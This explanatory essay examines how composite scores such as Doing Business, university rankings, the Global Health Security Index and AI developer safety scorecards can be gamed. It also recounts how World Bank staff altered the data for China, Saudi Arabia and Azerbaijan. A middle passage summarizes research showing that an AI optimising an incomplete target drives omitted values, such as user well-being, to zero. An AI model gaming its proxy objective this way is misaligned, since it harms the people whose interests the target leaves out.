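# Composite safety scores as targets for gaming, from Doing Business and university rankings to AI developer scorecards

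## How many indicators become one score

A composite score is one number, grade or rank calculated from many separate measurements. The World Bank used to rank countries this way by how easy they made it to run a business. Magazines rank universities this way, and the US government gives nursing homes between one and five stars. In the past few years, several organisations have started to grade AI developers on safety in much the same way. The rater is the body that collects the measurements and publishes the result, and the rated party is the country, university, nursing home or company being scored.

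Nobody can measure the safety of a company or the quality of a university directly, so raters look for many signs of it, such as whether the company has published a safety policy, how its product does on a test, and what its staff answer in a survey. Each of these signs is an indicator. A set of indicators that the rater reports side by side, with no total, is an indicator portfolio.

Scores can also be gamed, which means raised without improving the quality they are meant to measure. If inspectors judge a school on one examination, the school can drop whatever the examination leaves out. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a quality once people are judged by it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary data tended to break down once a central bank tried to use them to set policy. Gaming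 need not involve lying, but when it relies on supplying or recording false or misleading data, it is called misreporting. A portfolio of indicators makes both kinds of gaming harder. A school that drills its pupils for one examination gains little on nineteen other indicators, and anyone who reads the full list can see how lopsided the result is.

Most readers do not want to read through a list of indicators. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2020) says that ministers usually ask how their country is doing on some complicated matter, and then how it compares with other countries. A rank answers both questions at once. The standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008), describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators" but does not try to settle it. Aggregators think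 that a single score can capture something real, and that it attracts the attention of the press and therefore of politicians. Non-aggregators would stop at the list because they consider the choice of weights arbitrary. In practice, aggregation has prevailed. A 2006 survey cited in the handbook had already found more than 160 composite scores comparing countries.

When newspapers print the total score and buyers act on it, people judge the rated party by that total, so Goodhart's law applies to the total rather than the individual indicators. The protection against gaming that came from having many indicators then depends on how the rater combined them.

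### From a list to a number

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps, several of which are checks on the others. Five kinds of decision settle what number comes out.

The rater first chooses the indicators, and should define what is being measured before turning to the available data. The handbook acknowledges, though, that scarce data often force a compromise. It also warns against mixing an activity's inputs with its outputs. An index of innovation performance that counts research spending alongside new products gives credit for spending even if it produced nothing. A safety index that counts written policies alongside working safeguards has the same problem.

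Next the rater puts the indicators on one scale, since hospital beds and survey percentages cannot be added as they stand. The handbook lists nine ways of doing this. A common one, min-max normalisation, sets the worst result at 0 and the best at 1:

normalised score = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

Suppose the worst country has 2 hospital beds per thousand people and the best has 12. A country with 7 beds scores (7 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 0.5. If the best country had 52 beds, the same 7 beds would score 0.1. One extreme case can therefore push the other countries' scores into a narrow range, where differences between them hardly affect the composite score.

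The rater then gives each indicator or group of indicators a weight, which is its share of the composite score. The handbook says that weights are value judgements, whichever technique produces them. Most raters weight every indicator equally, but this is often less neutral than it looks. If five of seven equally weighted indicators concern paperwork and two concern accidents, paperwork makes up five-sevenths of the score. The rater may also be counting one thing twice if two indicators are closely correlated. For example, the handbook describes an index of "e-business readiness" that included both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. It leaves open whether this is double counting or whether the indicators measure two aspects of the subject that both belong in the index.

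The aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns the weighted indicators into the composite score. The usual rule is the weighted average:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is a normalised indicator, each w is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. Some other ways of combining indicators make it harder for a strong result to offset a weak one.

Last, the rater may convert the scores into grades or ranks. The Global Health Security Index, a 2019 ranking of 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics, also sorts them into bands. According to *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider and colleagues, 2020), countries with at least 66.7 points out of 100 are "most prepared" and those with 33.4 to 66.6 are "more prepared". France scored 68.1 and Germany 66.0, so a difference of 2.1 points put them in different bands.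 The United States scored 15.4 points more than France but got the same label. A rated party just below a cut-off therefore has a much stronger reason to find two more points than one in the middle of a band.

### What a weight buys

People tend to read weights as statements of importance. Raters encourage this. One way of setting weights is to hand a panel of experts 100 tokens and have them put more tokens on the indicators that matter more. In a weighted average, though, a weight works as a price. Take two indicators with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Losing one point on the first lowers the total by 0.3, and three extra points on the second bring it back to where it was. In general the total stays the same whenever

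change in x₂ = −(w₁ / w₂) × change in x₁

so the ratio of two weights is the rate of exchange between the two indicators. A good result on one can always make up for a bad result on another, at that rate, for as long as there are points left to gain. This is compensation. With a weighted average the rater permits it whether or not anyone on the expert panel thinks that, say, a good survey response can make up for a failed safeguard.

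A rater scores a hypothetical company on four indicators, each weighted 0.25, and the company has 40 out of 100 points on each. The effort needed to raise a score by ten points differs by indicator, and the company has eight units of effort available.

| Indicator | Start | Effort for 10 more points | After 8 units on policy and survey | After 8 units on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 40 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
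| Survey answers | 40 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Test results | 40 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Working safeguards | 40 | 8 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | **40** | | **60** | **42.5** |

Four units of effort on the policy and four on the survey raise the total score from 40 to 60, or 2.5 points per unit. The same eight units on safeguards raise it to 42.5, or about 0.3 points per unit. A manager told to improve the rating will therefore choose the policy and the survey. That choice could change if the indicators required different amounts of effort or had different weights.

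Whether the company has gamed the score depends on what the 80 for policy represents. If the firm wrote a better policy and now follows it, the firm may well be safer, although one unit of effort per ten points then looks like an underestimate. If it wrote the document and changed nothing else, it has gamed the score without making a false statement. Readers can't tell from the total which of these happened, and a company with 60 on all four indicators would get the same 60. A reader with all four figures would at least notice that the safeguards score had stayed at 40.

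### Stated weight and real influence

So far we have treated each indicator's weight as a measure of its influence on the total score. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) found in *Ratings and rankings* that weights are often a poor measure of this. To measure how much each indicator contributes to the differences between rated parties, they used the correlation ratio, which is the share by which the variation in the total would shrink, on average, if that indicator were held fixed.

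They open with a university dean who scores lecturers on publications, teaching, and a third indicator covering office hours and administration, each weighted one third. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each. Publications then account for about 78% of the variation in the total score, and the other two for about 11% each. The dean can correct this by rescaling all three to equal variance. But if lecturers who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7, then even after rescaling, publications account for only 23% of the variation and the other two for 66% each. (The shares can add up to more than 100% when indicators are correlated.)

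In real league tables, an indicator's influence can also differ from its weight. Paruolo and colleagues studied two world university rankings from 2008, rescaling the indicators' influences to sum to 1, as the weights do. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, the ratio of teachers to students, which was the main attempt to measure teaching, had a weight of 0.20 but an influence of 0.09. Opinion surveys of academics and employers together had a weight of 0.50 and, by the paper's figures, an influence of about 0.61. In the ranking by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the weights were either 0.10 or 0.20, but the influences all lay between 0.14 and 0.19. Academic performance adjusted for staff size had slightly more influence than the count of articles in citation indexes, even though its weight was 0.10 and the article count's was 0.20.

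A rater cannot always fix this by choosing better weights. For five indices, the same researchers calculated the weights that would give each indicator the influence the index's makers had declared. In four of the five, some of those weights would have had to be negative, so a better result on those indicators would lower the score.

Reputation mostly determined the rankings in the 2008 *Times Higher* table, so readers who believed that teaching accounted for a fifth of the differences between universities were mistaken. The published weight still mattered to a university trying to climb, because it determined how much one more point on the common scale would add to the total. An indicator that does little to separate the universities in a table can therefore still be a good way for one of them to raise its score.

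### A misleading total that nobody had gamed

The Global Health Security Index is a useful example because gaming is unlikely to explain its problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019, so governments had no earlier score to try to improve. The two organisations used public sources to answer 140 questions about each country, then grouped the answers into 34 indicators and 6 categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the general risk environment. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

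COVID-19 arrived within months, and by June 2020 both countries were among the worst hit. Kaiser and colleagues compared the index's ranking of 178 countries with a ranking by deaths per million people. Only 20 countries were within 20 places of the same position on both lists. Two unrelated rankings would have produced about 39, so at that date the index matched the death ranking less closely than a random ordering would be expected to.

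Part of the trouble was that high scores on some indicators made up for low scores on others. *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a clarification of the index that NTI published in April 2020, shows that the United States had the highest total in the world despite scoring zero on public confidence in government and ranking 175th of 195 countries on access to healthcare. Its strong laboratories, disease surveillance and trained epidemiology workforce more than offset both. When NTI counted only the indicators relevant to COVID-19, the American score fell to 76.8, which was still hardly a warning.

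All of this had been in the published tables, and the 2019 report had stated plainly that no country was fully prepared. But the overall result spread further than these details, including among politicians. In late February 2020 President Donald Trump cited the index as evidence that the United States was ready, saying "we're rated No. 1". A member of South Africa's parliament took comfort in the country's 34th place. Kaiser and colleagues admit they have little evidence that governments based decisions on the index, so the harm it did is uncertain.

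Later studies only partly support the early verdict on the index. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19 Response Capacities* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which dealt with mortality. Seven linked higher scores to higher mortality, three found no link, and three linked higher scores to lower mortality; one study is counted in both the first and last groups because its result reversed after 2021. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found the same reversal among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, where the correlation between score and death rate was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

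Some of the early paradox came from the death counts. Countries with good surveillance record more of their deaths, so badly prepared countries seemed to have fared better than they had. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma et al., 2024) corrects for missing data and population age, and finds that countries with better scores had lower death rates. *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly during COVID?* (Nuzzo and Ledesma, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about countries in general and treats the United States, with more than a million deaths, as a clear outlier. Jennifer Nuzzo helped create the index, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

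*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared scores from the index's 2021 edition with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the 2015–2019 trend, in 59 countries. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 points and emerging ones 47.4. To a considerable extent, the total score reflected wealth and stronger institutions, and it was of little use for telling one rich country from another.

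In the 2021 data, Jang and colleagues found a significant link to excess deaths for two of the six categories, early detection and the risk environment, and almost none for the other four. Their sample leans towards richer countries and the categories overlap, so this ranking is tentative. If it is roughly right, a health ministry would have learned more from those two scores than from the total that made the news.

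## When a combined score rewards real improvement and when it rewards gaming

The first Global Health Security Index came out before any government could prepare for it. But most ratings are reissued regularly under a published formula, so the rated party can work out in advance what would raise its total. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) presents a mathematical model of how the rated party chooses among the ways to raise it.

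In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the rated party divides a fixed budget of effort among several possible actions. The rater cannot see this division. It sees only the indicators, each of which rises with the effort that contributes to it, possibly with diminishing returns. The rater announces a formula for turning the indicators into a score, and the rated party chooses the division of effort that maximizes the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not count every attempt to raise a score as gaming, because a score that nobody could influence would also give nobody a reason to improve. They therefore ask when a formula can lead the rated party to choose the actions the rater wants.

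### A grade made of a test and homework

Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. One unit of effort adds 2 points to both the test and the homework if spent studying, 3 points to the test alone if spent cheating, and 3 points to the homework alone if spent copying.

If returns do not diminish, it is easy to see what each unit of effort adds to the grade. In the last column, the yield of both shortcuts rises from 3 points to 5.

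| Weight on test / homework | Studying | Best shortcut, yield 3 | Best shortcut, yield 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With a yield of 3, students cheat if the teacher counts only the test and copy if the teacher counts only the homework. If both count equally, students study, even though studying raises either mark more slowly. Any test weight between one third and two thirds also leads them to study.

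Kleinberg and Raghavan explain this by calculating how much effort it would take to replace one unit of studying. The student needs 2/3 of a unit of cheating to match the test points and another 2/3 of a unit of copying to match the homework points. That totals 4/3 units, so studying takes less effort. When the shortcuts yield 5 points per unit, the replacement takes only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of a unit. The student keeps both marks the same and puts the remaining fifth of a unit into more cheating.

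The teacher can't fix this by changing the weights, because one of the two pieces of work must carry at least half the grade, and a shortcut on that piece adds at least 2.5 points. Grading by the lower of the two marks doesn't work either, because the student can split the effort evenly between cheating and copying and get 2.5 points on each, compared with 2 from studying.

Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same test to every score that never falls when all the indicators rise, and that the rated party can always push higher by raising some indicator. If the rated party can replace the wanted effort with less effort of another kind and keep every indicator at least as high, no such score will make it choose the wanted effort. If it can't, a weighted average with the right weights will. The size of the budget and the rate of diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether any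 do. So when gaming takes too little effort compared with real improvement, the rater can't fix the problem by choosing a different formula of this kind.

### How many indicators it takes

The classroom result extends to longer lists. Suppose a unit of real effort raises all n indicators by r points each, while a unit of gaming raises just one of them by g points. Replacing a unit of real effort takes r/g units of gaming for each indicator, so a score can reward real effort only if

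n × r/g ≥ 1

A long list of indicators can protect a rating when real work improves all of them at once and each kind of gaming improves only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site that ranks by both ratings and number of visitors. The owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to turn up, but better food improves both figures. If gaming is ten times as productive as real work on any one indicator, the rater needs at least ten indicators for real work to match gaming overall.

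The condition depends on real effort raising many indicators at once and on gaming raising few. Suppose a company is rated on twelve indicators, real effort raises all of them together, and gaming is four times as productive as real effort on each. If the company has to game them one by one, matching one unit of real effort takes 12/4, or 3, units of gaming, so real effort can be the better choice. If a consultant who rewrites the company's documents can raise six indicators at a time at the same rate, two such jobs cover all twelve, and matching a unit of real effort takes only half a unit of gaming. Adding fifty more indicators would not help if the consultant's work raised those too.

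A long list is equally useless if every indicator needs its own real effort, as in the earlier example of a company with four indicators. Gaming any one of twelve such indicators instead of doing the real work takes a quarter of a unit, regardless of the other eleven.

When some indicators are easier to game than others, the rater adds up r/g for each one, and suitable weights exist only if the total is still at least 1. Suppose that studying raises both the test and homework scores by 2 points, while cheating raises the test score by 3 and copying raises the homework score by 5. The sum is 2/3 + 2/5, or 16/15, so suitable weights exist. Equal weights fail because copying would add 2.5 points to the grade and studying only 2. If the teacher gives the test 5/8 of the grade and the homework 3/8, each shortcut adds 1.875 points and studying still adds 2. In this simple case the safest weights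 are inversely proportional to how much gaming yields, so experts who assign weights by importance would arrive at them only by chance.

### When an equal balance rewards the shortcut

Combining indicators can also create a reason to game that did not exist before. Imagine a university that can put effort into teaching, which adds 3 points to a teaching indicator, or into research, which adds 3 to a research indicator. It can also run a publicity campaign that impresses the people who answer surveys on both, adding 2 points to each. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same pattern of numbers in one of their proofs.)

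If the rater publishes only the teaching indicator, a unit of teaching adds 3 points and a unit of publicity adds 2, so the university does better by teaching. The same goes for research. If the rater averages the two indicators with equal weights, a unit of teaching or research adds 1.5 points and a unit of publicity adds 2, so the university does best by putting everything into publicity. No other weights will get it to work on both teaching and research, because half a unit of each adds 1.5 points to both indicators, and the university can get the same result with only three quarters of a unit of publicity. The rater can still get one of them by giving it more than two thirds of the weight, but must then give up on the other. With many kinds of real work and many shortcuts, finding the largest set of real activities that one score can reward together is computationally hard.

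A combined score can rise while some indicators get worse, even when no one takes a shortcut. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) examines when a rater can guarantee that a higher score means no indicator got worse, using American hospital ratings as its case. The paper proves that a single number cannot guarantee this in general, but can if the indicators move together. If a hospital's deaths from pneumonia and from COVID-19 always rise and fall together, either figure can serve as the score. But if the hospital cuts pneumonia deaths by overusing antibiotics, it improves one indicator by worsening another, and the rater has to publish both. A weighted average guarantees only that a hospital that has raised it as far as possible cannot improve any indicator without making another worse.

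### What the rater would have to know

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the rater knows how much each kind of effort adds to each indicator. Real raters seldom know this, especially for gaming, which the rated party has reason to hide. The analysis also covers only one rated party, or several identical ones. A published index applies the same weights to parties that differ, and weights that lead one university to improve its teaching may lead another, with a better publicity office, to promote itself instead.

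They also assume that the rated party is perfectly rational and wants only a high score. In practice, many teachers, nurses and engineers would do good work without a rating, and some would refuse to cheat however much it raised their score. The result is best read as a description of the behaviour the incentives encourage. An organisation may not respond to those incentives, or may take years to notice them.

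Audits can fix a score that no choice of weights would fix. The model has no separate term for punishment, but an audit works much like a lower yield. If the teacher catches enough cheating and copying to bring the average gain down from 5 points to 3, equal weights work again.

### Effort that no indicator records

So far, at least one indicator has always reflected the real work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when the indicators miss some of it. They began with a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Such a teacher has not cheated, and the pupils do get better at what the test covers.

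Suppose the school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and cannot measure the rest at all, and that teachers would do some of both without any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of measured effort then reduces to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for everything else. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If both values are 1 and an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of everything else, the best reward is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best reward is zero, even though the measurement is perfect. But the two kinds of teaching may also help each other. With the same values, if an extra hour on basic skills makes the teacher willing to spend half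 an hour more on everything else, the best reward rises to 1.5.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of building work, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but can't easily measure care and attention to detail. Speed and care compete for the builder's limited attention, and a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, even if it's finished on time. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

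Raters decide whether to publish a total that customers, investors and regulators can act on. If the indicators leave out an important quality, and staff must split their time between that quality and the indicators, a more influential score can do more harm. Extra indicators help only if they measure the missing quality or something that rises with it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the extreme case of the same problem. Their subject is an AI system with an incomplete goal, but the mathematics applies to any persistent optimiser with limited resources. People care about several attributes of the world, and the optimiser's target includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the optimiser can reduce it further to gain a little more of an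 attribute the target includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four can fall below zero, and because attention is limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the target, since these are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a true total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards its target, all four reach 5 and the true total rises to 20. The system keeps shifting resources until diversity and well-being are at zero and revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each. The sum of the measured pair has then risen from 2 to its maximum of 14.1, but the true total has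 fallen to 14.1, below the initial 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove conditions under which optimising any incomplete target far enough will leave people arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, moving too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Many ratings will not meet the second condition, and a company with a small compliance budget may stop while the true total is still rising. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) had software optimise imperfect targets in thousands of simple simulated decision problems. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true objective first rose and then fell.

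One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to prevent the omitted attributes from changing, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. Another is to keep revising the target so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. Raters can do something similar by changing their indicators between editions, but this makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

### Averaging out mistakes

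Combining indicators also helps even when nobody is gaming, because averaging partly cancels the errors in individual indicators. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true quality plus an error. If the errors are independent and of similar size, averaging n indicators divides the typical error by the square root of n, so averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter.

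El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn, however, that the error in an average has as heavy a tail as the worst of its indicators. An error has a heavy tail if very large mistakes are rare but not negligibly so. Suppose nine of ten indicators are never wrong by more than a few points, and the tenth, an uncapped count of citations, is occasionally wrong by 300. The average is then occasionally wrong by about 30, which puts whoever benefits at the top of the table. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as a remark, not a theorem, and suggest using methods from robust statistics that limit the effect of extreme values. Scoring each indicator from 0 to 100 also gives some protection, because one false indicator in ten can then add at most ten points to the average.

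Heavy tails matter most for the top places, which make headlines. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when quality and errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. When quality is bounded and errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the correlation can turn negative. By their rough calculation, even a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with true quality may become counterproductive for selecting fewer than the top 14%.

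Those results rest on the assumption that errors are independent of quality, which gaming makes unlikely because a weak performer may have the most to gain from it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When quality and errors were normally distributed and quality varied more than the errors, choosing higher scorers still brought higher quality. But in a heavy-tailed case they constructed, where large errors tended to go with low quality, choosing ever higher scorers drove expected quality down to its minimum. They leave open which way of combining several measures would best prevent this.

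Averaging also works less well when the errors on different indicators are correlated. If the correlation between every pair is 0.25, averaging sixteen indicators reduces the typical error to about 55% of its original size, compared with 25% for uncorrelated errors, and adding more indicators cannot bring it below 50%. The consultant who raises six indicators at once produces this kind of shared error.

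A composite score can therefore be easier or harder to game than its parts. The student's balanced grade was harder to game than the test or the homework alone, while the university's average was easier to game than either of its two indicators. The difference depends on how easy gaming is compared with real work, and on how many indicators each of them affects at once. It also matters whether the easily gamed indicators have high weights, and whether the indicators leave out anything important that competes for the same effort. A rater can't learn most of this from its own methodology, because it depends on what people inside the rated organisations are able and willing to do.

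## Doing Business: how World Bank staff changed the data behind the ranking

In the previous section's models, the rater records every indicator honestly and only the rated party games the score. But at the World Bank, an international lender owned by its member governments, managers and staff altered the data themselves. For nearly two decades the Bank published its ranking of business regulation in an annual report, *Doing Business*. Politicians in developing countries cited their country's rank in election campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank's Doing Business Report* (2023), and the makers of other indexes used the results in their own.

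### From 490,000 data points to one rank

The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), describes how a team of about 60 staff and consultants produced the ranking. They sent questionnaires to respondents in 190 economies and turned the answers into about 490,000 data points a year, or roughly 2,600 per economy. They used these to calculate 41 indicators on ten topics, then combined the indicators into one rank for each economy. Some data points were counts, such as the number of procedures required to start a business, while others depended on how an analyst read a statute.

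The Bank combined topic scores using what it called "a simple averaging approach" (quoted in Yicai Global's *World Bank Ranks China 78th in Jobs Creation Reform Report*), so each topic made up a tenth of the total. In the World Bank's 2020 profile of Saudi Arabia, the country had 4 out of 12 points for legal rights in lending and 8 out of 8 for credit information. These 12 points out of 20 gave it a score of 60 for the topic "getting credit". A single judgement that added one point for legal rights would have raised the topic score by 5 and the total by 0.5 out of 100.

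Three people on the team were supposed to approve each set of data. The team then circulated the draft to staff across the Bank for comment. Every alteration the Bank later identified came after the draft had circulated, when the team was making its last corrections.

### How China stayed at 78

In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the data and why. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs the events of October 2017 almost day by day from 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

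China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials told Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, that this rank did not reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating, but also urged them to concentrate on reforms that would raise the rank under the existing method. On 11 October, a briefing for Kim's office put China 85th in the next edition. By the Bank's measure, China's regulations had improved, but those of the countries around it in the ranking had improved more. If the Bank had published the indicators without a rank, the new edition would have shown China making progress.

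A leader of the Doing Business team approved the report for printing on 16 October, with China ranked 85th. The next day Kim's aides met the team's leaders and asked how to improve China's rank. They had the team simulate a score for China that included data from Hong Kong, which *Doing Business* treated as a separate economy and ranked fifth in the draft. In the simulation, China rose to 70th. One aide then asked what adding Macao would do, but the team collected no data there.

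On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and now head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told the team that it could not use Hong Kong's data, for political reasons. The World Bank's *Azerbaijan Doing Business 2020* explains that for 11 large economies, the Bank averaged the results from the two largest business cities, weighted by population. A team leader suggested using only the better result from China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would also have helped other countries that China was competing with. On 19 October the senior director of the department responsible for the report told Georgieva that the idea would not work. He suggested publishing the real figures and explaining why China had slipped.

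Later that day, according to the team's leaders, Georgieva asked Simeon Djankov to see the report through to publication. Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business*, was then her adviser. She denies asking him, and he denies any part in the revision, but Machen and colleagues found emails in which he approved the changes.

Djankov and a small group of team leaders looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to other data in the report. A Chinese law on lending against collateral met both criteria. Experts disagreed about its effect, so the team could defend a higher mark, and no other country had the same law, so no other country's data would have to change. The team also changed China's data on starting a business and paying taxes. Together, the three changes returned China to 78th, its rank the year before.

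An increase of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale raised the country's rank by seven places. ANI (2020), an Indian news agency, quotes the Bank's review of December 2020, which corrects the score from 65.3 to 64.5 and the rank from 78 to 85. Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* quotes the same published score and the same two ranks, and Machen and colleagues describe the gain as nearly a point.

Staff rejected two changes that outsiders could have noticed in the published method, which helps explain the one they chose. A new rule for combining cities would have applied to every two-city economy, and adding Hong Kong would have made China the only country with data from three cities. Altering the mark for one statute affects only one country and looks like an analyst's ordinary judgement. With some 2,600 data points per economy, a few will nearly always be uncertain enough to change, and a longer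 list contains more of them. A long list can protect a score against manipulation by a rated party, but it did not stop staff who could edit the data directly. They needed to add less than one point to China's score and could make the changes wherever they would attract the least attention.

Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist until 2018, had warned of this weakness. He resigned after questioning changes to Chile's place in the ranking. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he treats the later events as confirmation that country ranks were easy to manipulate.

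The altered rank also distorted later comparisons. In April 2020 the World Bank (2020) was still saying that China had risen 47 places, from 78th to 31st. The rise from the corrected rank would have been 54 places, so the change meant to make China look better also understated its later progress.

### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan

In 2019 the pressure was instead over the list of the ten most improved economies, which appeared in each edition. The draft list for the 2020 edition put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the department that produced the report, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. One manager recalled him arguing that nobody would believe the report if a country under such economic and social strain came first. A team member went to Jordan to check its reforms and found that the data were correct.

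The team then looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia instead. On 30 September it gave the country an extra point for its treatment of debts, which raised the legal rights index from 3 to 4, and reduced the time that firms supposedly needed to comply with a new value added tax. The change to the index alone added half a point to the country's total score, more than half the gain that had moved China up seven places. The team also changed the tax figure for the United Arab Emirates because it had a similar tax system. Djankov told the investigators that the request had come from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East and North Africa department, but both denied it.

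Staff changed Azerbaijan's data in the other direction, lowering its score by nearly two points. Djankov suspected that the country's government had improperly influenced the local contributors who answered the questionnaires, which would also have been a way of gaming the ranking. The team rechecked the data and confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but Djankov still had it withhold credit for reforms on three topics.

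Djankov also rushed in a new method of scoring the protection of minority investors. A colleague had proposed it during that year's cycle, and the team usually consulted governments and introduced such changes in a later edition. After learning that the method would lower Azerbaijan's score, Djankov introduced it within weeks, which also changed the scores of many other countries. This change is harder to judge than the others because the department's later managers considered the method technically sound and consistently applied. Djankov maintained that it made the report more accurate, but conceded that he might have been wrong to introduce it immediately. Even when a reform is sound, a rater that times it according to whom it will hurt is manipulating the result.

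The Bank published corrections in December 2020. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (2020) reported the results for all four countries, and Report.az's *World Bank: Azerbaijan is one of ten most reformist countries in world* (2020) added that Azerbaijan had gained six places.

| Edition | Economy | Figures altered | As published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
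| 2018 | China | 3, in its favour | 78th | 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 2, in its favour | Top improver | Not the top improver |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 1, in its favour | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 3, against it | 34th, outside the ten top improvers | 28th, among the ten top improvers |

A change of nearly two points moved Azerbaijan six places, while a change of 0.8 points had moved China seven. Ranks are easiest to alter where countries' scores are closest together, because a small change in score can then move a country past several others.

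### Why the Bank's checks failed

The World Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said managers had pressed them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done so. Those eight reported the alterations to the department's new management in June 2020. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the problem public that August.

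The auditors counted 112 changes made to the data for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after the drafts had circulated within the Bank. None had documented approval from the department's management. Nine also lacked a properly documented reason. These were the same nine that staff had reported, which is some evidence that the problem was not much more widespread. The Bank's own review of five editions also found no irregularities for other countries, but it covered only late changes, so it could have missed figures altered earlier in the year.

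More diligent checking would not have been enough. The team had not completed the three-person review for 801 of 2,170 entries before the 2018 draft circulated within the Bank. For the 2020 edition it missed only 1 of 2,221, yet six of the nine alterations were in that edition. Five of the nine had passed all three reviewers, who were on the team under pressure. Eleven people could also unlock a country's data after the team had submitted it, and the system did not alert managers or keep a record when they did.

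Staff had reasons not to complain. Machen and colleagues report that junior employees believed the orders about China came from the top of the Bank and that they might lose their jobs if they refused. Some were on short-term contracts and might have had to leave the United States if they lost them. During work on the 2020 edition, Djankov told a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Nobody took concerns about the data to the department's management until he had left.

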